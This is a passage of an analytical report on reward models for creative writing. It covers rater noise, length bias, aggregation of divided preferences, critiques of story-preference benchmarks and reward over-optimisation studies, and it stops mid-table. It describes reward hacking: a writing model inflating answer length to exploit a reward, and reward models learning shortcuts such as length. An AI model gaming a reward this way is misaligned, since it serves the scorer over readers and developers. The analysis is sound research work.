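Agreement among experts shows that they apply similar standards, but those standards may not be right for everyone. Writers from similar programmes may have learned to dislike the same things. Whether a phrase seems clichéd also depends partly on what someone has read. "A candle in the wind" is worn out for an editor who sees it every week, but it may be new to a person who reads two novels a year. The editor could correctly call the phrase common and still misjudge how that person will respond.

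*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses a dataset of 317 million preference judgements of 2.8 million texts. It bases its definition of creative work on the idea that a field, meaning people such as editors, juries and voters, decides what its products are worth. That idea is a sensible description of how books win prizes or stories rise on a forum, but it doesn't determine whose judgement should prevail when a jury and the voters disagree.

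The opposing view is that each audience is the authority on what moves it. This is most convincing for emotional resonance and relatability. Maria may be wrong about whether Ruth's story is original, but an expert can't tell her that it didn't make her cry or remind her of her father. If a developer wants a model to write for people like Maria, the developer should measure their responses, because an expert's score is at best a prediction of them.

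It is hard to decide who belongs to an audience under this view. Marco and colleagues cite a proposal to average ratings only within groups of readers who share a social or professional background, on the grounds that such groups are internally consistent. College-educated lay readers don't seem to be consistent, since with a kappa of 0.08, two of them would choose the same passage only about 54% or 55% of the time. Their average is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them will like. Smaller groups might agree more, and some reward models are designed to represent several audiences separately, but each group then supplies fewer ratings to learn from.

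The two views conflict less if experts and intended readers answer separate questions. Experts could judge whether the prose is fresh and well made, while the intended readers report whether the story moved them and they recognised their own lives in it. The developer could then test how well the experts' scores predict the readers' responses.

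## What does a reward model learn from these ratings?

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the ratings. This includes preferences that many raters share, but also any habit that shows in the texts they choose, such as favoring long stories. Purely random mistakes do less damage because nothing in a text predicts them.

### Random mistakes shrink the gaps

Suppose 90% of readers truly prefer one opening, A, to another, B, but each rater picks the wrong one 20% of the time. This is roughly the error rate implied by ten people's repeated choices between chatbot answers. A gets votes from most of its supporters and from the few supporters of B who slip:

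0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

In the Bradley-Terry model, if a text wins a share p of the votes, its reward exceeds its rival's by log(p / (1 − p)). The mistakes therefore reduce A's lead from 2.20 to 1.05, about half what it should be.

| Readers who prefer A | Votes for A with 20% mistakes | True reward gap | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
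| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Rating mistakes shrink the strongest preferences the most. More ratings would not restore the original gaps, but they would make the order more certain. If 60% of readers prefer A, the mistakes nearly triple the number of ratings a developer needs to be equally sure that A is ahead.

A reward model's ranking of texts is reliable only if raters' mistakes are about equally common for every text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model ranks texts by their average value to raters if the random variation in raters' judgements is the same for all texts. But the study of kidney patients found that hard choices are less stable than easy ones, so mistakes may be more common for some texts than for others.

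If everyone read carefully, a subtle story might beat 80% of its rivals and a plainer one 75%. But if hurried raters pick the wrong winner in 20% of the subtle story's comparisons and only 5% of the plain story's, the stories' recorded win rates are 68% and 72.5%. The plain story then gets the higher reward, even though no rater dislikes subtlety.

### Systematic errors don't cancel out

Suppose instead that 20% of raters always pick the longer text while the rest judge quality. When two texts are equally good, the longer one gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60% of the votes. The reward model learns to add about 0.41 to the longer text's reward for length alone. It applies this length bonus to every new story it scores, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove it.

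The Reddit stories in LitBench show how this happens. Before Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs by length, the longer story won about 65% of them. The researchers trained one reward model on 1.03 million pairs without this balancing. Its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Another model, trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to when the stories were posted, levelled off at 65%. Both did worse than the same small model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

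This comparison somewhat favours the filtered data because the researchers filtered the test pairs the same way, and a model that relies on length will do badly when length is balanced. It still shows that a very large dataset doesn't remove a bias that runs through all of it.

Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model to prefer human-written stories to ones by language models. It picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected by chance. They suspect that it had learned a different shortcut, recognising superficial signs of human writing instead of judging the story.

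They then replaced the human stories in these pairs with stories by a language model that had seen the human versions, so that both stories in a pair looked machine-written. Their final model did much better, but the stories it chose still mixed very short and very long sentences more than the benchmark's preferred stories did. Human authors tend to vary their sentences this way, so the model may be treating a common feature of human prose as a sign of quality.

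### One score for divided readers

Raters can sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken or biased. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what mood they are in or which question they were answering. A reward model has to combine all these contexts into one score, which can produce surprising results.

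Suppose readers compare three openings, one quirky, one plain and one dull. Of these readers, 60% rank the quirky opening first, the plain one second and the dull one last. The other 40% find the quirky opening irritating and rank the plain one first, the dull one second and the quirky one last.

| Opening | Share preferring it to the quirky one | To the plain one | To the dull one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
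| Quirky | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Dull | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the developer collects the same number of votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model gives the plain opening the highest reward. It predicts that about 58% of readers would prefer the plain opening to the quirky one, when only 40% do. If we remove the dull opening from the dataset, the quirky opening gets the highest reward.

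Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this follows a general rule. With enough data and a model that can give each text any score, Bradley-Terry rewards rank texts by their average chance of beating the others. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count. It favours texts that few people put last, so a story that most readers love can score lower than one that nobody dislikes. A text's reward also depends on which other texts the developer included.

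Pairwise choices also don't record how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention those grants less. Poorer students then lose information they badly need so that the majority can have slightly more convenient answers.

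The same thing could happen with emotional resonance. Suppose 30% of readers rate one story 10 out of 10 and the rest rate it 4, while everyone rates another story 5. The first story has the higher average, 5.8 against 5.0, but 70% of readers would choose the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from choices alone, no matter how many choices it has.

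A reward model trained to predict numerical scores would learn the average. But averaging assumes that one reader's 10 means the same as another's, and raters don't use scales that consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The danger is smaller for fiction. A developer might reasonably decide that a story a third of readers love is worth more than one everybody finds acceptable, but can't base that decision on a dataset of choices alone.

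Hidden context also arises when a dataset mixes answers to different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a chatbot dataset in which half the choices were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness choices preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness choices and 25.1% for the model trained on both. If a developer pooled answers to "Which is better written?" and "Which moved you more?", the reward would probably be a similar blend, and its users could not tell how much each question contributed.

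One response is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each text instead of a single number. When Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this, the text explained 89% of the predicted variation for the helpfulness choices and 77% for the harmlessness choices, but only 53% when the two were mixed. The drop shows that something outside the text affected the ratings, and it appeared even though the model had no data on which question each rater had answered.

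*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a dataset where several people scored each chatbot answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Scores differed by at least two points for 43% of the answers, and 24% were polarising, with both low and high scores. The model predicted a distribution with more than one peak for 63% of the polarising answers, but also for 38% of the answers whose scores were within a point of each other. A second peak is therefore weak evidence that readers are divided.

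### How well can a reward model predict Reddit votes?

Fein and colleagues trained their LitBench models on stories posted before 2023 and tested them on 2,480 pairs of later stories. Their best Bradley-Terry model picked the story with more upvotes 78% of the time. A generative reward model, which answers by writing "A" or "B", did about equally well. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, while smaller open models scored between 58% and 66%. These judges are now several generations old, so specially trained models may no longer have an advantage.

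It is harder to say what the models learned to predict. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. Many losing stories felt dry or confusing, but they rarely lost because of grammatical mistakes. Upvotes therefore seem to measure something readers care about. But people reading many short answers to one prompt on a forum may favour a clever punchline over a quiet story like Ruth's, and an upvote doesn't show whether the reader was moved, amused or impressed.

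Upvotes also reflect who votes and why. Fein and colleagues cite research finding that people upvote for reasons that include altruism and a wish to express their individuality. They also note that Reddit's users are reported to be disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and say their dataset reflects the consensus of these groups.

Some of the results may also be luck. A pair with 14 upvotes for one story and 10 for the other passes all the filters on vote counts. If two stories were equally popular and voters acted independently, counts of this size would typically differ by about five votes, so a lead of four is weak evidence of which story readers prefer. Many losing stories in LitBench had close to ten upvotes, although some winners were far ahead.

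Fein and colleagues tested whether the reward model's preferences apply to new machine-written stories by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write sets of 64 stories for 40 of the prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers from the United States and Britain compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers preferred the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. The best LLM judge did no better than chance.

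The 78% is how often the reward model predicted which story won overall, while the 57% is the share of individual votes for its favourite. If about 58% of readers preferred the model's favourite in every pair, leaving out those who chose neither, a majority of 11 readers would choose it in about 71% of pairs. The model may therefore predict what a group prefers almost as well as before, although these pairs should have been easier to predict because they were the extremes of a set of 64. Its choice would still make little difference to any one reader, who would prefer the story it rated worst to the one it rated best about two times in five.

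### What if both texts are competent?

WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset in *Beyond Correctness*, is a harder test. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of them for serious problems with grammar, facts or following the prompt. Three raters scored the rest. On the dataset's 1,800 pairs, four sequence classifiers, the usual kind of reward model, averaged only 52.7% accuracy, and LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The best generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses, reached 81.8% in English.

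The researchers conclude that most reward models have learned to detect objective errors but can't recognise creative quality, and that recognising it may require explicit reasoning. The first conclusion is plausible, but several problems weaken the results.

The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of the three raters scored the same text higher, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were not very different in length. The first requirement is weak because it can only remove pairs where at least one rater scored the two texts equally. If all three raters have a preference, at least two must agree. Even if raters chose scores from 0 to 3 at random, about 63% of pairs would still meet it. The required gap makes the labels more reliable, but the third rater may have preferred the other text in many pairs.

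The lengths don't appear to be well matched either. In English, the standard deviation of length is 1,802 for the chosen texts and 593 for the rejected ones, so the difference in length within pairs must have a standard deviation of at least 1,209. If the two texts in each pair had similar lengths, the two standard deviations would also be similar. The researchers instead interpret the gap as a sign that creative work varies in length while mediocre work is formulaic.

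A model could exploit this without judging the writing. If the lengths of chosen and rejected texts followed bell curves with the same average and these standard deviations, a rule that always picked the text whose length was further from the average would be right about 80% of the time. Real lengths don't follow a bell curve, and a few very long texts may account for much of the spread, so this doesn't show that the best model used such a rule. The researchers could rule it out by testing how well length alone predicts the choices.

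There also seems to be an error in the table of results:

| Type | Reward model | Chinese accuracy | English accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence classifier | AceMath-7B | 53.5% | 46.8% |
| Sequence classifier | RM-Mistral-7B | 55.6% | 62.6% |
| Sequence classifier | Skywork-Llama-8B | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| Sequence classifier | Skywork-Gemma-27B | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Generative | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 50.3% | 56.8% |
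| Generative | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| Generative | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% | 81.8% |

AceMath-7B, a small model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-27B, a much larger general one, have the same English average and the same English scores in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth, they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Such different models are very unlikely to match so closely, so somebody probably copied a row by mistake. Leaving out both rows would raise the average for sequence classifiers only from 52.7% to 54.7%, but the copied row may be part of the evidence for the claim that larger reward models are no better than smaller ones.

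The comparison between the two types of model is also uneven, because it sets the average for all the sequence classifiers (52.7%) against the best result for any generative model (81.8%). The six generative results average 64.6%, so the gap between the averages is 12 points, not 29. In English, RM-Mistral-7B did slightly better than two of the three generative models, and its 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far above what guessing could explain.

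Reasoning is probably not what matters. Two of the generative models are the same size and both reason before they choose, but their English scores differ by 25 points. LLM judges with stronger reasoning did no better than others on these pairs. When Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to explain its choice first, its accuracy on LitBench fell to 72%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B may have some other advantage, such as better training data.

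The researchers also report that accuracy varies widely between genres, for instance from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it has only about 11 pairs. These two scores would then be two and nine correct answers out of 11. A model that guessed would get two or fewer right, or nine or more, about 7% of the time, so among 21 models and several small genres we should expect a few such results by chance.

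### Who decided which story was best?

StoryAlign's test set, StoryRMB, has 1,133 items. Each contains four stories for the same prompt, and the reward model has to score the best one highest. GPT-4o was the most accurate existing model, at 66.3%, and Xia and colleagues' StoryReward-Qwen reached 75.0%. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs, because guessing would be right 25% of the time with four stories and 50% with two. If the best story had the same lead over each of the other three, 66.3% would correspond to about 86% on pairs, and 75.0% to about 90%.

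Several reward models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing, and one scored only 14.9%, so these models must have learned preferences that conflict with the test's answers. Most existing models did worse when the correct answer was a human-written story, which suggests that they prefer machine-written ones.

Whether that preference is a mistake depends on where the answers came from. People ranked all four stories from scratch in 230 items, about a fifth of the total. In another 394, raters checked a ranking that four language models had largely agreed on. If a rater couldn't decide, the language models' ranking stood. In the remaining 509, Xia and colleagues assumed that the human-written story was the best, and raters confirmed it. The researchers dropped a further 91 items where the raters were unsure.

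Checking a proposed answer is easier than choosing one, but it may also make raters more likely to agree with it. The two kinds of proposal can also bias the answers in different directions. Xia and colleagues tried a separate method that uses a language model to score stories. It found the best story in 94% of the items with only machine-written stories but in 54% of those with a human-written one. The first figure may be high partly because language models helped to choose the answers. The second may be lower because the method undervalues human writing, or because the human stories were not always as much better as the researchers assumed.

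### Scores where raters differ

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied disagreement directly. They took 50 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had 25 people rate each of 15 answers per request from 1 to 5. Another 25 people chose between the two answers in each of ten pairs per request, bringing the total to 31,250 ratings. The requests cover many kinds of writing besides stories, and raters judged overall quality, so the data don't measure emotional resonance.

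Jiang and colleagues compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models, as well as LLM judges and other language models. The correlation was clearly lower for answers that people rated about equally and for answers they disagreed about. The researchers argue that reward models give quite different scores to answers that people like equally well on average, so training would push a writing model towards one of them for no good reason.

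This is a serious concern, but correlations would fall in these groups even if the reward models were equally good everywhere. Removing the best and worst answers leaves less variation to predict, just as agreement between raters falls when every story is competent. The average rating is also less certain for divisive answers. If individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.24. A perfect reward model could then reach a correlation of 0.90 with the measured averages if the answers' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 0.71 if that standard deviation is 0.24.

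Jiang and colleagues have enough ratings to test this by splitting the 25 raters into two groups and checking how well one group's averages predict the other's for the same divisive answers. If one group's averages still predicted the other's well where reward models couldn't, the models would be missing a real preference.

The paper is better known for its claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence doesn't establish this, partly because nobody measured how much people's answers would resemble each other. These criticisms concern the similarity of the answers, so they don't undermine the ratings.

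### How accurate could a reward model be?

An accuracy of 65% would be poor on arithmetic problems but could be excellent on choices between stories, because readers disagree. If 65% of readers prefer the same story in each pair, a reward model that always picks that story will still mispredict about 35% of individual choices.

One fairer standard than 100% accuracy is how often a second person agrees with the first person's choice. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses this standard for a reward model trained on peer reviews of scientific papers. A second reviewer agreed with the first reviewer's preference only 61.0% of the time.

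But a model can predict a reviewer's choices better than a second reviewer can, because the second reviewer has quirks of their own, while a model can learn what reviewers generally prefer. By the formula used for literary taste, if two people agree 61% of the time, a model that always knew the more popular choice could be right up to about 73% of the time. A model with 65% accuracy would then be better than a second reviewer but could still improve. The college-educated lay readers who judged imitations of famous authors agreed with each other only about 54% of the time. By the same formula, a reward model could predict one of those readers' choices at most about 64% of the time without knowing something about that reader.

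The limit is higher when a majority vote determines the correct answer, but it can still be well below 100%. Suppose 70% of readers prefer A. A majority of three raters will choose A 78% of the time, so a model that always knows what most readers prefer will appear to be wrong on 22% of such pairs. If only 55% of readers prefer A, a majority of three will choose A 57% of the time. We can't calculate a comparable limit for LitBench, because vote totals don't show how often a second group of readers would pick the same winner.

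Researchers can raise the limit by removing pairs where raters were unsure or nearly tied, as in LitBench, WritingPreferenceBench and StoryRMB. This gives cleaner labels but changes what the test measures. Suppose readers have a clear favourite in 40% of a developer's pairs and are almost evenly split on the other 60%. A reward model that is right 90% of the time on the first group and guesses on the second would score 90% on the filtered test, but 66% on all the pairs (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50%).

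Contested pairs may be especially common in training, and accuracy is the wrong measure for them. If readers are split almost evenly between two drafts, a reward model should give both nearly the same reward. But a model that gives one draft a much higher reward will still agree with about half the readers, so it will score the same on accuracy as a model that correctly treats the drafts as equals.

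## What happens to the writing when a model is optimised against the scores?

Optimising a model against a reward usually improves its writing at first, even when the reward tracks quality only loosely. Random errors in the reward make the improvement smaller than the rise in scores. The writing starts to get worse when the model learns to produce more and more of a feature that earns reward without pleasing readers.

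### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a model writes 16 openings for Ruth's story and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, so that quality tends to rise with score but with a lot of scatter. The expected gain in quality is then

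0.4 × 1.77 = 0.71 standard deviations.

A draft at that level is better than about 76% of what the model writes. With a perfect reward model, the gain would be the full 1.77, and the draft would be better than about 96%.

| Drafts to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

The gap between score and quality grows as the model writes more drafts, but quality never falls. Random error only increases the number of drafts needed for a given gain in quality. If the correlation between score and quality were 0.69 instead of 0.4, four drafts would give the same gain as 16 do here.

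Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general rule for this case. If the reward is the true quality plus an independent error, then

expected gain in quality = gain in reward × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error),

where each V is a variance. A correlation of 0.4 makes the fraction 0.4², or 0.16. A draft that scores five points above average is therefore only 0.8 points better on average, and a developer who took the reward at face value would expect six times the real improvement.

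The rule assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the errors either do too or stay within narrow limits. If the reward model occasionally made an enormous error, the top draft out of thousands would usually have won because of one, and its expected quality could fall back towards the average. It would not fall below the average if the errors were unrelated to quality, because a better draft would still have a better chance of winning.

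A reward model can also turn raters' random errors into a consistent bias. Suppose stories that open with a lighthouse happened to win a few more comparisons than they deserved. A reward model trained on a small dataset may then give a bonus to every story with a lighthouse. Using it to pick the best of 16 drafts does little harm, because few of the drafts will have one. But reinforcement learning makes lighthouses more common at every step, so the language model may end up putting one in every story. More ratings would remove this bonus, but not one that comes from a habit many raters share.

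### A reward that stops tracking quality

A reward model can also be accurate on the texts raters read but badly wrong about the texts training produces. In the opening about Ruth's father, the labels on the fuse box and the good scissors suggest what he was like. Suppose raters compare openings with up to four labelled objects and tend to prefer those with more. The reward model learns to add one point per object, but the true benefit of n objects is n − 0.1n², because readers eventually tire of them.

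| Labelled objects | Reward | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | −7.5 |

In a dataset with equal numbers of openings containing zero, one, two, three and four objects, reward and benefit have a correlation of 0.98. Yet training towards this reward eventually ruins the opening, while selection with a correlation of only 0.4 kept improving it in the earlier example. A high correlation on existing texts therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimise, because its errors may grow as the writing changes.

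Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline. Paying people to rate text at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and trained smaller reward models on most of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

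The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the small model's scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the writing model and its starting point, the large model's score followed

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and
d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the later results for up to 60,000 drafts.

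Choosing the best of n drafts goes far past the peak in quality only when n is very large. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so its square root, d, is about 1.35 for 16 drafts and 2.43 for 1,000. If quality peaked at 1,000 drafts, a developer would need about 50 billion for it to fall back to its starting level. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, since each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already changed.

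The experiment also shows that consistent raters aren't enough to prevent over-optimisation. The labels always favoured whichever answer the large model scored higher, so they contained no slips and didn't vary with mood or taste. The decline came entirely from the small models' failure to learn the large model's scoring. Larger reward models and more data both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

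Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the best quality the model could reach for a given amount of drift. It acted much like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their calculations suggest that collecting new ratings during training and refitting the reward model should help more.

These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and the experiment involved no readers. The large model's scores may not have matched what people wanted, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't detect this second source of decline. The decline could therefore be worse with real raters.

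*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in models trained directly on chosen and rejected texts, without a separate reward model and with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear formula for its effect. Developers therefore can't use Gao and colleagues' work to calculate how many ratings would be enough for stories.

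### Training on 200,000 human choices

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on a writing reward at Tencent. The reward model learned from 200,000 pairs of texts in which people had picked the better one. The raters considered quality, style, how well the text followed the request and the reading experience, so the reward measures overall preference. The paper lists emotional depth among the qualities the reward captures, but the raters didn't score it separately.

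A second model checked whether each text met the request's explicit requirements, such as a word limit. For each prompt, the writing model produced several drafts, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If a draft broke a requirement, the researchers cut its reward to below the group's average. In their example, three drafts have rewards totalling 19, and the one that breaks a requirement has a reward of 8, above the average of about 6.3. Cutting that reward to 4 lowers the average to 5, so training makes the draft less likely.

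They compared this mixed reward with three others, starting from the same model each time. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model.

| Training reward | Writing score (out of 10) | Wins against reference answers | Complex instructions followed | Simple instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
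| Requirement check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Simple average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR's mixed reward | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

The model trained only on the writing reward got the highest reward scores of any model during training, but its answers grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) and it became worse at following instructions. In one test, the researchers asked for a concise message from a chief executive for a staff handbook. This model wrote a very long one, which they scored 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for RLMR's version.

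Liao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the reward instead of improving its writing. Their table only partly supports this, since the writing score rose from 6.14 to 7.05 and the win rate doubled. The paper's text gives the new score as 6.35, which would be a much smaller improvement. The judge may also have shared the reward model's bias toward long answers. The clearest damage was to instruction following, which the reward model had apparently not learned to weight heavily enough from the raters' choices.

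Claude models judged the writing in these tests. They had no part in producing the reward, but LLM judges and human raters can share a bias towards length, so the researchers also had people evaluate 200 of the answers. RLMR beat the writing-only model in 45.5% of these comparisons and the model trained on a simple average in 33.5%. Raters could call a tie, so RLMR could still have won more often than it lost, even though both figures are below 50%.

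The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. Counting every comparison that RLMR didn't win against the writing-only model as half a win gives exactly this number (45.5 + 54.5/2), but that method would be correct only if RLMR never lost. The paper also doesn't say whether these raters also supplied the training data, so the human result may partly show that the model learned its own raters' tastes.

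The study also covers little fiction. Only 51 of the 890 test prompts are in the categories "fiction" and "story", so a random sample of 200 would include about 11. Plans, business letters and official documents are all more common. RLMR is therefore good evidence that a writing reward can improve one quality at the expense of another, but weak evidence about stories.

### Training on screenwriters' and other models' choices

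*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes RLCS, an Alibaba project that deals only with fiction. A model receives character profiles, the plot so far and an outline, and writes the next part of the story. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations, and the researchers used the screenwriters' choices to train a reward model that explains its reasoning before it picks the better continuation.

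The screenwriters recorded only their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning. For the first stage of training, Li and colleagues kept the roughly 1,400 pairs where Gemini chose the same story as the screenwriters, regardless of which story came first. For the second stage, they used the remaining pairs and added pairs that no person had compared but on which several language models agreed.

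It is unclear how much of the reward comes from people. The main text describes a mixture of screenwriters' and models' choices, while an appendix says the preference data came from machine annotations. Either way, the first stage favoured examples where human preferences matched Gemini's, and the added pairs contained only preferences that language models shared. A story that screenwriters loved for a reason the models missed would have had less influence.

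The instructions for the machine labels cover plot, character, logic and pacing. The closest criterion to emotional resonance is whether the pacing leaves "appropriate resonance", meaning a lingering effect. The reward model's explanations are supposed to cover emotional engagement, but its final choice combines this with the other criteria.

Readers then compared stories for 300 new prompts.

| Compared with RLCS | RLCS won | Tie | RLCS lost |
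|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning is the most informative, because it shows what that step added. RLCS's advantage over Gemini may have little to do with the reward, because RLCS had also trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and some 5,000 excerpts from published novels.

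The ordinary reward model agreed with screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using the Bradley-Terry formula and RLCS's two results, we estimate that readers would prefer stories from the model trained against this reward to the untrained model's about 56% of the time. The estimate is rough and counts ties as half a win, but it fits the best-of-16 calculation, in which a reward that is mostly noise gives a small improvement and does no harm.

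Li and colleagues don't say who the readers were or whether any of them had helped to train the reward model. They report collecting separate scores for coherence, creativity and engagement, but give results only for overall preference. The readers preferred the stories this training produced, but we can't tell whether those stories were more moving or whether a different group would have agreed.

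### Why do the stories become more alike?

Raters may also prefer familiar writing. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raters tend to favour answers that a base model gives a higher probability. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives a high probability to answers that resemble much of what people have already written. The raters' preference, called typicality bias, remained when the answers were equally correct.

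A small typicality bias can have a large effect after training. With the KL penalty from the first section, the model that maximises the objective gives each text a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is its probability under the starting model and r is its reward. Suppose several openings are equally good and their rewards differ only by typicality, so that r = α × log ρ. Their new probabilities are then proportional to

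ρ^(1 + α/β).

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 3. The table shows the result for four equally good openings.

| Opening | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth enters the silent house | 40% | 64% |
| Ruth finds an old photograph | 30% | 27% |
| Ruth argues with a neighbour | 20% | 8% |
| Ruth finds a labelled lasagne | 10% | 1% |

In this example, raters would choose the silent house over the lasagne only about 53% of the time. Few researchers would notice such a slight preference, yet training makes the silent house opening 64 times as common as the lasagne opening, up from four times. Real training usually stops before it reaches this limit.

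The evidence for typicality bias is less direct for fiction than for answers to questions. Researchers can match two answers for correctness, but they have no similar way to ensure that two stories are equally good. A familiar story may also be easier to follow, which is a legitimate reason to prefer it.

Ratings of single texts can't reveal the loss of variety. Each reader who sees one story about a silent house may like it, and only someone who reads several of the model's stories will notice the repetition. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites research by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar.

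The same paper cautions that training does not always reduce variety. When the researchers trained models on example texts, without preference data, the output became more varied than the target in some cases and less varied in others. However, they cite earlier work in which preference training in particular reduced variety.

Some of the variety may be recoverable. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee instead of one. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling worked about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, and sometimes worse. With 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the range with a plain request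 and 84.3% when it also had to state probabilities. The tasks didn't involve writing stories, but the result suggests that most of the gain in variety may come from asking for a list.

Other developers change the training itself. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours rare answers among the good ones and another that rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Developers who use these methods have to decide how much weight to give novelty, since raters' choices between single texts don't determine it.

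### Does preference training explain how AI fiction differs from human fiction?

The Creativity Index estimates how much of a text someone could rebuild from snippets already on the web. The less they could rebuild, the higher the score. According to Marco and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and that training models on human preferences lowered the models' scores by about 30.1%.

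The second figure is more useful here because it concerns a change that came with training, whereas the gap between authors and models could have many other causes. But developers usually train a model on example answers before they use preferences, so a comparison between a base model and a finished chatbot would include the effects of both steps. The index also measures only whether the wording is new, so a string of random words would score very well.

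In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared much newer models with published authors. They took 10,272 short stories from published books, had a language model work out a writing prompt from each one, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Another language model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time. On a sample of 240 answers, agreement between people and the model was 0.84, measured by Cohen's kappa.

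| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
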